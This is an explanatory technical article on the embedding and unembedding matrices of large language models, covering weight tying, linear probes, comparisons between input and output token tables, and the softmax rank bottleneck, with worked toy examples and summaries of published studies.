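# The unembedding matrix and hidden states in large language models: shared structure, linearity and probing

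## What the embedding and unembedding matrices are, and what a probe does

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Two matrices, or tables of numbers, connect that vocabulary to the rest of the model. The embedding matrix, W_E, supplies the vector that represents each token when it enters the model. For each position in the text, the model then holds a vector of d numbers, called the hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. The unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the last layer's hidden state into a score for every token that could come next.

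Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's hidden states to find out what information the model holds. Results from the last hidden state need more careful interpretation, because the model only uses that vector by multiplying it by W_U. This raises the question of how W_U constrains the vector. A second question is whether relations between tokens, such as "king" to "queen" or "3" to "4", appear as linear structure in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Both answers affect what we can conclude when a linear classifier recovers some property from a model with, say, 95 percent accuracy.

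The word "embedding" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a token's row in W_E, which is the same whatever text surrounds the token, or a hidden state, which depends on all the text so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, noted the second usage and preferred another name. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call the last hidden state the "embedding" and a token's output vector its "unembedding". Later work on the same theory, such as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), uses "context embedding". Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, use "output embedding"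 for W_U. The safest terms are "hidden state" for the vector that depends on context and "token vector" for a row of W_E or W_U.

### From a token to a probability

Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. W_E and W_U each have V rows and d columns, with one row per token. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, V is about 32,000 and d is 4,096, so each matrix holds about 131 million numbers. Some authors use the equivalent convention of writing W_U transposed, with d rows and V columns, and putting the hidden state on the left of the product.

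The forward pass starts with a lookup. Given a text of T tokens, the model copies the T matching rows out of W_E, and these are the first hidden states, h_0. Every layer then adds to them, in two steps. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer ℓ computes

h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attn is the attention module, which consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, all vectors shorter than d. For each position, the head takes the dot products of its query with the keys of that position and earlier ones, and divides them by the square root of the query's length. A softmax then turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. The head uses the weights to average the values, and a fourth matrix maps the result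 back to length d. Only attention moves information between positions. The MLP, a small two-layer network, treats each position separately and computes W_2 σ(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2, where σ is a nonlinear function and the inner vector is usually much longer than d.

Since both steps only add, one can write out the hidden state after the last layer L as a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + Σ_ℓ [Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)]

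Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there until some later layer adds its negative.

The model normalizes h_L before the output. Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain; it may also add a learned bias. The result is the final hidden state, h. Elhage and colleagues and Barez and colleagues leave normalization out of their formulas, reasoning that it amounts to a fixed linear map and shift plus one scalar that depends on the input. The fixed part can be merged into the adjacent weights, and the scalar multiplies every layer's contribution by the same factor. This simplification is reasonable, but merging the gains into W_U rescales its columns, which changes the lengths of its rows and the angles between them. Anyone who loads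 W_U from a software library therefore needs to know whether the library has already merged the gains.

The last multiplication gives the logits, the scores before softmax. If u_v is the row of W_U for token v, then

logit of v = u_v · h, or for all tokens at once, W_U h

which is a list of V numbers. A few models add a bias for each token, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) mentions. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

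P(v) = exp(u_v · h) / Σ_w exp(u_w · h)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Because h is a sum (up to the normalization scalar) and the dot product is linear, every logit is also a sum, with one term for the input row, one for each attention module and one for each MLP. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) starts from this decomposition. Its statement that the unembedding projects the last state "to the token embedding space" can mislead, because the product is a list of scores, not a vector of length d.

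Softmax depends only on differences between logits. If 10 is added to every logit, the factor exp(10) cancels. Adding the same vector to every row of W_U therefore changes no prediction, since it moves every logit by the same amount. Park and colleagues note that this makes the origin of the space of output rows arbitrary. Only differences between rows affect predictions, so statements about how "close to zero" a token lies need care.

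### A model with four words

To illustrate the formulas, suppose a toy model has d = 2, no normalization, and a vocabulary of four words. The first coordinate of each output row represents royalty, and the second represents gender. The final hidden state is h = (0.5, 1).

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, −1) | −0.5 | 0.03 |
| woman | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.24 |
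| king | (3, −1) | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| queen | (3, 1) | 2.5 | 0.64 |

The logit of "queen" is 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5. Its exponential is 12.18, and the four exponentials add up to 18.92, so the probability of "queen" is 12.18 / 18.92 = 0.64.

Now subtract the logit of "king" from that of "queen". The answer is 2, and there is a second way to reach it:

u_queen · h − u_king · h = (u_queen − u_king) · h = (0, 2) · (0.5, 1) = 2

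This number is the logarithm of P(queen)/P(king), so the model gives "queen" e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of "king". Given that the next word is one of the two, the probability of "queen" is 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88. This is the same formula as a logistic regression on h with weights (0, 2) and no intercept. Every pair of rows in W_U gives such a classifier without any fitting, and the algebra holds for any two tokens in any model that ends in a linear layer and a softmax. If the model has per-token biases, they only add an intercept.

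In the toy model, "woman" minus "man" is also (0, 2), so the same direction separates the male word from the female word in both the common pair and the royal pair. Park and colleagues build their account on this case. Their Theorem 2.2 covers a concept, such as male versus female, for which all the row differences point the same way, along a direction they write γ̄. For any pair that expresses the concept, the log-odds of one word against the other equal α (h · γ̄), where α is a positive number that may differ from pair to pair. If the toy rows for "king" and "queen" were (3, −2) and (3, 2), α would double for that pair and the direction would stay the same.

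It follows from arithmetic that one pair of rows acts as a classifier, but the argument depends on the premise that hundreds of pairs share a direction. That premise is a claim about what training did to W_U, and it could be false for a given relation or model. In the toy model it holds by construction.

### One table or two

W_E and W_U have the same shape, so a designer can use a single table for both, setting W_U = W_E. This is called weight tying. Press and Wolf recommended it for the recurrent networks of the time. They reasoned that the rows of the two tables should have similar properties, because a network should respond similarly to synonyms in its input and give similar scores to interchangeable words in its output. Tying also saves parameters. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the two tables make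 up over 73 percent of all parameters in Pythia 70M, a very small model that keeps them separate, and about 9 percent in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-2 ties its tables and Llama 3 does not.

The two matrices do different jobs, since a row of W_E has to be useful to the first layer, while a row of W_U has to distinguish one token from all the others in a dot product with h. Elhage and colleagues warn against taking the name "unembedding" to mean that W_U undoes W_E. They consider a model with no layers, in which the current token's row of W_E goes directly to W_U. The score of token v after token t is then u_v · e_t, where e_t is t's row of W_E. The best such a model can do is reproduce how often v follows t, for example by giving "Obama" a high score after "Barack". If W_U undid W_E, the model would predict "Barack" again instead. In every larger transformer, this direct term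 is still part of the sum that gives the score.

Tying would limit this layerless model. With u_v = e_v, the score of "Obama" after "Barack" would have to equal the score of "Barack" after "Obama", because a dot product does not depend on order. In a real tied model, the layers in between have to break that symmetry. *Rethinking Weight Tying* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2026) points out that sharing a table also does not make it its own inverse. The output table undoes the input table in their sense only if the d × d matrix W_Uᵀ W_E is the identity. In the tied toy model, this matrix has 20 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so converting a vector to scores and back multiplies its royalty coordinate by 20 and its gender coordinate by 4.

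### What a linear probe measures

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on texts with known labels, stores the hidden state at some layer and position for each text, and fits a linear classifier or regression to predict the label. The model's own weights stay as they are. The probe has the form

ŷ = g(W_probe h_ℓ + b_probe)

where W_probe has one row of length d for each class, and g is a softmax for classes or simply the identity for a numerical target. One can train probes on token vectors in the same manner. The form is that of the model's own output layer, which is in effect a linear classifier with V classes. They differ in where the weights come from. Training fits the rows of W_U together with the hidden states they multiply, whereas a probe arrives afterwards and takes its weights from whatever separates the labelled examples. Park and colleagues give the obvious hazard: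 if the French texts in a sample are mostly about men, a probe for gender can learn to detect French. The difference between two output rows has no such labelled sample to be misled by.

High accuracy on unseen texts shows that a probe can decode the property from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) think that much of the literature conflates these two claims, and they define each for a stated model, location in the model, property and distribution of texts. The property is linearly decodable at that location if some W and b keep the expected error of W h_ℓ + b, over that distribution, within a stated tolerance. The model uses this representation if a specified change to h_ℓ produces the corresponding change in the output, so testing for use requires intervening on the hidden state rather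 than only fitting a probe.

The toy model illustrates both. Subtracting (0, 2) from h = (0.5, 1) reverses the sign of the gender coordinate. The logits become 1.5, −0.5, 2.5 and 0.5, and "king" now has the probability of 0.64 that "queen" had before. The combined probability of the two royal words stays at 0.73. So the model uses the second coordinate only for gender.

Suppose the hidden state also has a third coordinate, which is 1 inside quotation marks and 0 elsewhere, and all four output rows have the same number for that coordinate. A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) detects quoted text without error. But the coordinate shifts all four logits by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift, so the predictions don't change. Barez and colleagues call such information "leftover", because earlier layers may have used it and nothing removed it afterwards.

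High accuracy can also mislead in other ways. The probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the label, as word frequency does with part of speech, or it may be flexible enough to fit noise, which researchers test for with control tasks. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the property may be missing or may be present in a form that no linear map can extract.

Whether the model uses a direction is easier to determine at the final layer than in the middle of the model. Only W_U receives the final hidden state, so one can work out from the output rows whether a change along a given direction would alter any prediction. A hidden state from the middle of the model also feeds the attention modules and MLPs of every later layer, including those at later positions in the text. A direction may therefore have no effect on the logits when one applies W_U to it directly, as some of the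 methods known as lenses do, but still have a large effect through those modules. One can find out only by intervening on the running model.

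## Checking whether the input and output matrices share structure

A probe on token vectors can reveal something specific to a model's input side only if W_E and W_U are separate matrices. The configuration file usually shows whether they are. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the field is `tie_word_embeddings`, and if the file omits it, the default for that model class applies. Loading both matrices and comparing them entry by entry is safer. However, if a library has merged the normalization gains into W_U, a tied model appears to have two separate matrices, even though W_U is just W_E with rescaled columns.

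Tying is now mostly a feature of small models. Lopardo and colleagues and Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, between them cover these families:

| Family | One shared table | Separate tables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and larger |
| Llama 3 | the small Llama 3.2 models (1B, 3B) | 8B and larger |
| Gemma 3 | all sizes, up to 27B | none |
| SmolLM2 | 135M | |
| OLMo 2 and 3 | none | all sizes |
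| DeepSeek-V3 | none | 671B |

Developers usually untie larger models because the two tables take up only a small share of their parameters, but Gemma shows that size alone doesn't determine the choice. All the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. Developers can change the setting between generations, so a 2026 model's setting can't be safely inferred from its predecessor's. Some newer models have no learned input table. Shravan's LightningLM models, released in 2026 with 2 to 120 billion parameters, compute each input vector from the token's bytes and their positions, then apply one learned projection, so they have no input table that could be tied to the output table.

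### Comparing two separate tables

Separate tables may still arrange the tokens in similar ways. The simplest comparison takes the cosine of the angle between a token's two rows,

cos(e_v, u_v) = e_v · u_v / (|e_v| |u_v|)

and averages it over the vocabulary. Within one model this number has a clear meaning, because both tables use the coordinates of the residual stream. If it is high, the direct path from input to output tends to favour repeating the current token. If it is near zero, the direct path has no such tendency, but the tables may still be closely related, since one could be a rotated copy of the other. Between two separately trained models, a value near zero means almost nothing, because nothing in training makes their coordinates agree.

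The Procrustes method deals with this by finding the rotation (or reflection) Q that brings one table as close as possible to the other:

minimize ‖W_E Q − W_U‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The solution takes one singular value decomposition, W_Eᵀ W_U = A Σ Bᵀ, which gives Q = A Bᵀ. A rotation leaves all lengths and angles within a table unchanged. High cosines after rotation therefore show that the tokens have much the same arrangement in both tables, up to differences in row length.

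Dropping the constraint on Q gives ordinary least squares, with the solution

M = (W_Eᵀ W_E)⁻¹ W_Eᵀ W_U

M can stretch some directions and shrink others, so a good fit no longer implies that tokens have the same neighbours in both tables, only that one table is linearly predictable from the other. Linear predictability is often what matters for probing. If u_v ≈ Mᵀ e_v, then a probe with weights w on the output rows gives w · u_v ≈ (M w) · e_v, which is a linear probe on the input rows. A linear probe on W_E could therefore find whatever a linear probe finds in W_U, to the accuracy of the fit.

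Both fits have many free parameters, so even unrelated tables score above zero. For two tables of independent random numbers, the expected cosine is about √(d/V) after the linear fit and about 0.85 √(d/V) after the rotation. OLMo-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has d = 2,048 and V of about 50,000, which gives 0.20 and 0.17. Shuffling the rows of one table and repeating the fit gives a better baseline, because real tables often have a component that all rows share, which raises every cosine whether or not individual tokens match. Fitting on some tokens and scoring the others guards against overfitting, but the shared component still raises the scores.

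When two models differ in d, one can instead count, for each token, how many of its ten nearest neighbours in one table are also among its ten nearest in the other. This requires no fitted map, but high overlap may partly reflect spelling. Shravan found that the nearest input rows to "run" in six models, tied and untied, were mostly the same word with a capital, a leading space or a punctuation mark, rather than "running" or "ran".

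### The original case for tying

Press and Wolf also found that tying the two matrices improved the predictions of recurrent networks. Inan, Khosravi and Socher independently recommended tying in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers* (2016). Standard training treats every wrong word as equally wrong, so they added a loss term that gives partial credit to words whose input vectors are close to the correct word's. They argued that training with this loss should make the output matrix match the input matrix, so a designer may as well use one matrix for both. GPT-2 and BERT later adopted tying.

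Bertolotti and Cazzola argue in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis* (2024) that tying the input and output matrices assumes the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. In their analysis, two tokens get similar output rows when they tend to follow the same contexts, and similar input rows when they have the same effect on what comes next. Tying uses one matrix for both kinds of similarity, which does little harm when they coincide, as they often do in ordinary text. But "a" and "an" never fit before the same word, which is a reason for their output rows to differ even though they have almost the same meaning. How much tying hurts a model then depends on how well its layers can compensate for such cases.

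Press and Wolf also noticed that the tied table in their networks developed more like a separate output table than like a separate input table. The update rules suggest why. If the correct next token is y, the gradient of the loss −log P(y) with respect to the output row of token v is

(P(v) − 1) h for v = y, and P(v) h for every other v

Training updates every row of W_U at every position in the text, moving the correct token's row towards the hidden state h and each other row away from it in proportion to its token's probability. In the input matrix, only the rows of tokens that occur in the text receive a gradient, which must first pass back through all the layers.

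### Evidence from tied and untied transformers

Lopardo and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in modern transformers. The ideal experiment would train two identical models, one tied and one untied. They instead found public models that come close. Their best pair is two training runs of OLMo-1B, a tied one from February 2024 and an untied one from July 2024, which share their core architecture but used different versions of the training data. They also compared GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) with Pythia-2.8B (untied), and Qwen3-4B (tied) with Qwen3-8B (untied). For the first two pairs they computed the average cosine between matching rows:

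| Tables compared | No alignment | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| OLMo: untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo: untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Pythia input and Pythia output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |
| Pythia output and GPT-Neo | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Pythia input and GPT-Neo | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |

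The no-alignment column shows that a token's input and output rows in an untied model are close to perpendicular. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) found the same in several other untied models. After a rotation, however, the untied OLMo tables reach 0.440, compared with 0.17 for random numbers, so the input and output tables share a good part of their structure, but in different coordinates.

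The tied OLMo table matches the untied model's output table much better (0.719) than its input table (0.525). The match with the output table is also closer than the match between the untied model's own two tables (0.574), even though the tied and untied models were trained on different data. Neighbour overlap shows the same pattern for OLMo, at 73 percent with the output table and 50 percent with the input table. For Qwen3 the figures are 71 and 37 percent, although the models compared also differ in size.

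The evidence from GPT-Neo and Pythia is weaker. The overlaps between the two families are 41 and 37 percent, while Pythia's own two tables overlap by 61 percent, so family differences seem to outweigh the effect of tying. The paper's running text also gives 0.440 instead of 0.518 for the linear map between Pythia's tables.

Lopardo and colleagues then compared each row of the untied OLMo-1B's input and output tables after 20,000 training steps with its random starting value. The average cosine was 0.87 for the input table and 0.56 for the output table, so the output table had moved much further. In Pythia-1B, the input table had largely caught up by the end of training, when the averages were 0.32 for the input table and 0.21 for the output table. They also trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradients reaching the shared table from the input and output sides. The output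 side supplied roughly 70 percent of the total gradient norm over the first 1,000 steps.

To test whether this imbalance causes the resemblance, they trained the tied model again for 10,000 steps with the input-side gradients multiplied by five. The table's cosine with the untied input table rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its cosine with the untied output table fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but very small. If the 70 to 30 split had otherwise stayed the same, the fivefold increase would have given the input side about two thirds of the total, but the table still resembled the output table far more. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient balance determines which role dominates. Their experiment supports the idea that gradient size contributes, but something else, such as the direction of the gradients or the number of rows they reach, probably matters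 more. They also ran each setting only once, so they could not measure how much these cosines vary between random seeds.

### The cost to early layers and to performance

Lopardo and colleagues argue that an embedding table shaped for output works less well as an input table. They tested this with the tuned lens, which predicts the model's final output from an earlier hidden state by applying a correction fitted for each layer and then W_U. At the input layer, the fitted lens's predictions diverged from the model's real output by about 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits for the untied one, and the gap between the two models narrowed over later layers. The hidden state at the input layer is just the current token's row of the input table, so the comparison there measures how easily a fitted map can turn those rows into predictions of the next token.

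Lopardo and colleagues found larger gaps in the other pairs, about 17 against 7 bits for GPT-Neo and Pythia and 25 against 12 bits for the Qwen3 models. If divergence is measured in the usual direction, from the final distribution to the lens's, a lens that gave every token the same probability would diverge from the final output by at most log₂ V bits, which is 15.6 for GPT-Neo and 17.2 for Qwen3. Values above that limit suggest that the fitting had not converged. The gaps may therefore reflect how hard the lens is to train more than what the early layers contain. Lopardo and colleagues also caution that later layers may compensate for the difference.

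Untying the input and output matrices has a small and inconsistent effect on performance in the available comparisons. In *Rethinking Embedding Coupling in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Chung and colleagues pretrained multilingual BERT-style models, which averaged 62.7 on a cross-lingual transfer benchmark with separate matrices and 62.3 with a shared one. The untied model had 92 million more parameters during pretraining. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues trained very small OLMo-style models both ways. Untying lowered the loss from 6.78 to 6.68 in their 4-million-parameter model but raised it from 4.59 to 4.62 in their 75-million-parameter model (both counts exclude embeddings). This doesn't fit the idea that larger models gain more from untying, though 75 million parameters is still tiny.

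Shravan's controlled experiment provides less direct evidence. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with the byte-based input reached a validation loss 0.083 lower than the ordinary tied model, averaged over three seeds. But the byte-based model also had a separate output table, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the byte-based vectors from the effect of untying.

### Does tying spread token vectors out?

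Researchers disagree on whether tying the input and output matrices makes token vectors more evenly spread across directions or more bunched together. This matters when measuring similarity between tokens, because even unrelated tokens have high cosine similarity when their vectors are bunched together.

Guha computed the cosine between the rows of different tokens in the input tables of 45 open models, and summarized each model by ε = μ + 2σ, where μ is the mean of these cosines and σ their standard deviation. The models fall into two groups, with ε either below 0.1 or above 0.2. Nearly all models in the high group have tied tables. For example, the tied Qwen3-4B has an ε of 0.21, while the untied Qwen3-8B has 0.06. Width alone cannot explain the split, because Llama 3.2 1B (tied) and TinyLlama 1.1B (untied) both have d = 2,048, but their ε values are 0.28 and 0.06. Exceptions include Gemma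 3 27B, which is tied but has an ε of 0.07, and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which have separate tables but ε values of 0.23 and 0.28.

Kulkarni and colleagues find the opposite. One of their measures is the effective rank of W_U, which they compute from its singular values σ_k:

exp(−Σ_k p_k log p_k), where p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

Effective rank is expressed as a percentage of the maximum, so 100 means equal strength in every direction. In the 28-million-parameter models, the effective rank was 81 percent with tying and 74 percent without, and the average cosine between rows was 0.69 with tying and 0.79 without. The 4-million and 75-million models showed the same pattern.

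Guha compares tied tables with untied input tables, while Kulkarni and colleagues compare them with untied output tables. Both findings can be true if the rows of a tied table are more bunched than those of an untied input table and less bunched than those of an untied output table.

This order has a plausible explanation. Adding the same vector to every row of W_U doesn't change the softmax output, so training does little, apart from weight decay, to stop a separate output table from acquiring a large shared component. In a tied model, that component also enters every input state, where it does affect the computation. A separate input table starts with random rows that have no shared component, and it changes little early in training. Testing this explanation would require measuring all three tables in models that differ only in tying.

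A vector that all of a table's rows have in common also makes these numbers harder to interpret, because it raises μ directly. Guha reports mean cosines from 0.1 to 0.9 in his high group, but a table could fall in that range because of such a vector, even if its rows are well separated once the vector is subtracted. Shravan therefore subtracts the mean row before computing cosines. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models and found that two training settings, batch size and weight decay, strongly changed the effective rank. Among their 4-million-parameter models with a loss near 6.5, it ranged from 10 to 80 percent, a far larger difference than tying made. Guha's models come from many developers with different training settings, so his comparison cannot isolate the effect of tying.

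Machina and Mercer's *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024) studies the hidden states of the last layer, not the token tables, though it is often cited in support of Guha's side of this dispute. Lopardo and colleagues cite it as evidence that the untied Pythia models have more evenly spread representations than tied models. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the spread of last-layer hidden states varied much less between models than the spread of W_U and did not follow it, so evenly spread hidden states are weak evidence about either table.

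### Pseudo-inverse tying

Ordinary tying does not make the output table undo the input table. Gu and colleagues propose a form of tying that does. They build both tables from one V × d matrix Z, whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1, and one d × d matrix T, which is symmetric and has only positive eigenvalues:

W_E = Z T⁻¹ and W_U = Z T

Because ZᵀZ = I, the product W_Uᵀ W_E = T ZᵀZ T⁻¹ equals I whatever values T takes during training. For an existing model, the method factors the embedding table into a matrix with perpendicular unit columns, which becomes Z, and a symmetric positive matrix. For a new model, it starts from a random Z. By default, it then freezes Z and trains only T along with the rest of the network.

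Gu and colleagues report gains mainly when they continue training an existing model. The training loss of Granite4-350M fell to 2.76, against 3.48 with ordinary tying, and that of Qwen3-0.6B to 3.34 against 3.53. Of three Cerebras-GPT models, two improved and one got worse (3.71 against 3.52). Models trained from scratch did clearly worse with the method at all three sizes. The largest, with 1.2 billion parameters, ended at a loss of 4.17 against 2.91, or a perplexity of 65 instead of 18. Gu and colleagues suggest that the constraint is too strict early in training. If they kept the default in these runs, with Z random and frozen, a more specific explanation is that the tokens keep random positions relative to each other. T can only stretch them all in the same way, so the model cannot move two related tokens closer together. After fine-tuning on code and mathematics problems, most of the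 continued models scored slightly higher with the new method, while all the models trained from scratch scored slightly lower.

The paper's evidence for the problem itself is harder to accept. It says that the input and output sides of an ordinarily tied model drift apart during training, and reports a cosine distance of 0.01 to 0.12 between them. But an ordinarily tied model has only one table, so the same procedure applied to both sides should give exactly zero. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The zero it reports for the new method follows from the method's construction and is not an experimental result.

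Like ordinary tying, the method also makes the direct path from input to output symmetric, because u_v · e_t = z_v · z_t, where z_v and z_t are rows of Z. The layers in between still have to break this symmetry.

### What follows for a probe on token vectors

In a tied model, a probe on the "input embeddings" is also a probe on W_U, and the evidence from OLMo and Qwen3 suggests that output prediction did most to shape that table. If a linear probe recovers part of speech from it with high accuracy, that result does not show whether the rows encode part of speech because early layers need it or because nouns compete with other nouns to be the next word. In an untied model, one can train the same probe on each table. If it succeeds on W_U and fails on W_E, the property is specific to the output table. If it succeeds on both, the linear map between the tables can help show whether the two probes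 rely on the same structure.

Token frequency is a likely confound, and tying the input and output matrices changes where it appears. Lopardo and colleagues plotted the length of each row against the token's frequency in English text, for OLMo-1B after 10,000 steps. In the untied input table, nearly all lengths were still between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their starting values. In both the untied output table and the tied table, length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then declined for the most common tokens. A probe for any property that varies with frequency can use this relationship. Dividing each row by its length removes the most obvious cue, but the row's direction can also encode frequency. Mu and Viswanath, cited by Shravan, found that the mean vector and the few strongest directions of word embeddings mostly reflect frequency. A probe's accuracy can be compared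 with that of a baseline that predicts the label from frequency alone.

Tying also does not put intermediate hidden states in the coordinates of W_U. In a tied model, the hidden state before the first layer is a row of W_U, because the input and output share one table. After that, attention modules and MLPs add vectors in whatever directions later layers can use, and the loss applies W_U only to the final hidden state. The OLMo-1B pair is consistent with this, since the tied model's early states were harder to translate into output predictions than the untied model's, even though its input and output tables were identical. Pseudo-inverse tying would not change this, because its condition, W_Uᵀ W_E = I, constrains only the two tables, not what the layers between them add.

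## Working out what the output layer requires of the final hidden state

The output layer limits which probability distributions a model can produce, whether or not the model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices. It also determines which changes to the final hidden state h can lower the training loss. Anything else about h is free to vary, and a probe can detect it as easily as something the prediction depends on.

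### How many distributions d numbers can produce

Suppose we run a model on N contexts and stack the final hidden states as the rows of an N × d matrix H. The logits for all the contexts are then H W_Uᵀ, a matrix with N rows and V columns. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed d. Softmax changes this very little, because the logarithm of its output is

log P = W_U h − log(Σ_w exp(u_w · h)) **1**

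where **1** is a list of V ones. Every list of log-probabilities is therefore a combination of the d columns of W_U and the list of ones, so the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, give this proof and add two special cases. The limit drops to d if some change to h already raises every logit by the same amount, and a per-token bias can raise it by one. In Llama 2 7B, the log-probabilities of 32,000 tokens always lie in a space of at most 4,097 dimensions.

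In the four-word model from the first section, d is 2, so the log-probabilities have three dimensions instead of four. The restriction comes from u_queen − u_king = u_woman − u_man, which makes the odds of "queen" against "king" equal the odds of "woman" against "man" for every h. Therefore P(queen) × P(man) = P(king) × P(woman). The model cannot give "king" and "woman" a probability of one half each, even in a context where those are the correct probabilities. If it gives the two words equal probabilities, each can be at most one quarter.

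*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) uses the same four words as its example, and credits Chang and McCallum (2022) with the general result that a single hidden state cannot produce some distributions with several peaks. The parallel offsets that make gender a single direction also prevent a single hidden state from producing this distribution.

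Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named the general problem in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. Let A be the N × V matrix of true log-probabilities, with every true probability above zero. They proved that if d < rank(A) − 1, no network can match the true distribution in every context, however powerful its layers. Logits give the right distribution only if they equal A up to a constant added to each row, and adding such constants changes the rank by at most one. Correct logits therefore have rank at least rank(A) − 1, but the model's logits, H W_Uᵀ, have rank at most d.

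Yang and colleagues could only hypothesize that language has such a high rank, because nobody has access to the true distribution. They argued that a low rank would mean that a few hundred basic meanings could be combined to give all the others, which seems implausible. Their indirect evidence came from a mixture of softmaxes, which computes several softmax distributions from several vectors and averages the probabilities, so the rank limit no longer applies. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, the mixture lowered the test perplexity of a strong recurrent network from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters.

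Kanai and colleagues removed the limit without adding parameters by replacing exp(z) in the softmax with exp(z) times a sigmoid of z, and this also beat softmax. But when they used the sigmoid alone, which removes the limit too, the model did no better than softmax on their larger dataset, so a higher rank is evidently not enough to improve predictions.

The theorem also does not quantify the error. Even tiny deviations can raise a matrix's rank, so a real A almost certainly has a rank above d + 1, but some matrix of rank d + 1 may be very close to it. Models in 2017 had a d of a few hundred, and current ones have a d in the thousands.

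Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, show that the rank limit need not affect which token is most likely or what probability it gets. They place the rows of W_U at V different points on a circle, which takes only two dimensions, and set h to α times the row of the token that should be most likely. At α = 0 every token has probability 1/V, and as α grows the chosen token's probability approaches 1. The correct probability lies between these values, so some α gives it exactly. They also cite a result by Basri and Jacobs (2026) that extends this to more complex truncated distributions.

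This proves that suitable weights exist, but they would be very impractical. With 50,000 evenly spaced points, neighbouring rows are so similar that giving a token ten times the probability of its neighbour requires an h with a length of about 290 million. The rows of a trained W_U do not lie on a circle, so a token's row could in principle lie where no h makes that token the most likely. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) found that this rarely happens in practice.

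### The gradient at the final hidden state

The loss for a correct token y is −log P(y) = −u_y · h + log Σ_w exp(u_w · h). Differentiating it with respect to h gives

∂L/∂h = Σ_v (P(v) − y_v) u_v

where y_v is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Both the P(v) and the y_v sum to 1, so the weights on the rows sum to zero. One can therefore rewrite the gradient as Σ_v P(v) (u_v − u_y), a combination of differences between rows. If a direction is perpendicular to all row differences, the gradient at h has no component along it.

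In the four-word model with h = (0.5, 1), suppose the correct word is "queen". The three wrong words contribute as follows:

| Word | Probability | Row minus row of "queen" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.237 | (−2, 0) | (−0.474, 0) |
| king | 0.087 | (0, −2) | (0, −0.174) |
| man | 0.032 | (−2, −2) | (−0.064, −0.064) |

The sum is about (−0.54, −0.24). Training moves h in the opposite direction, so both coordinates rise. Royalty rises more than gender because the most probable wrong token, "woman", differs from "queen" only in royalty.

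Godey and Artzi argue that a small d is mainly a problem at this step. The gradient with respect to the logits is the list P(v) − y_v, which has V entries, and multiplying it by W_Uᵀ leaves only d numbers to train all the earlier layers. The part of the list that is perpendicular to the columns of W_U is lost. On 10,000 web documents, they found that this part had 95 to 99 percent of the gradient's norm in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models.

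The surviving part of the gradient has 14 to 31 percent of the original length, not 1 to 5 percent, because the lost and surviving parts are perpendicular and their squared lengths add up. This agrees with the reported cosines of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between the full gradient and the surviving part. A random d-dimensional subspace would preserve about √(d/V) of the length, which is 0.20 for d = 2,048 and V = 50,000. So trained output matrices seem to preserve about as much of the gradient as a random subspace would. They could in principle preserve more, since fewer than 1,000 components capture 70 percent of the logit gradient in Pythia-1B.

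However, the "lost" part of the gradient describes changes to the logits that no change to h could produce, and the gradient at h is still exactly right. Whether losing this part harms training is an empirical question, which Godey and Artzi tested in two experiments.

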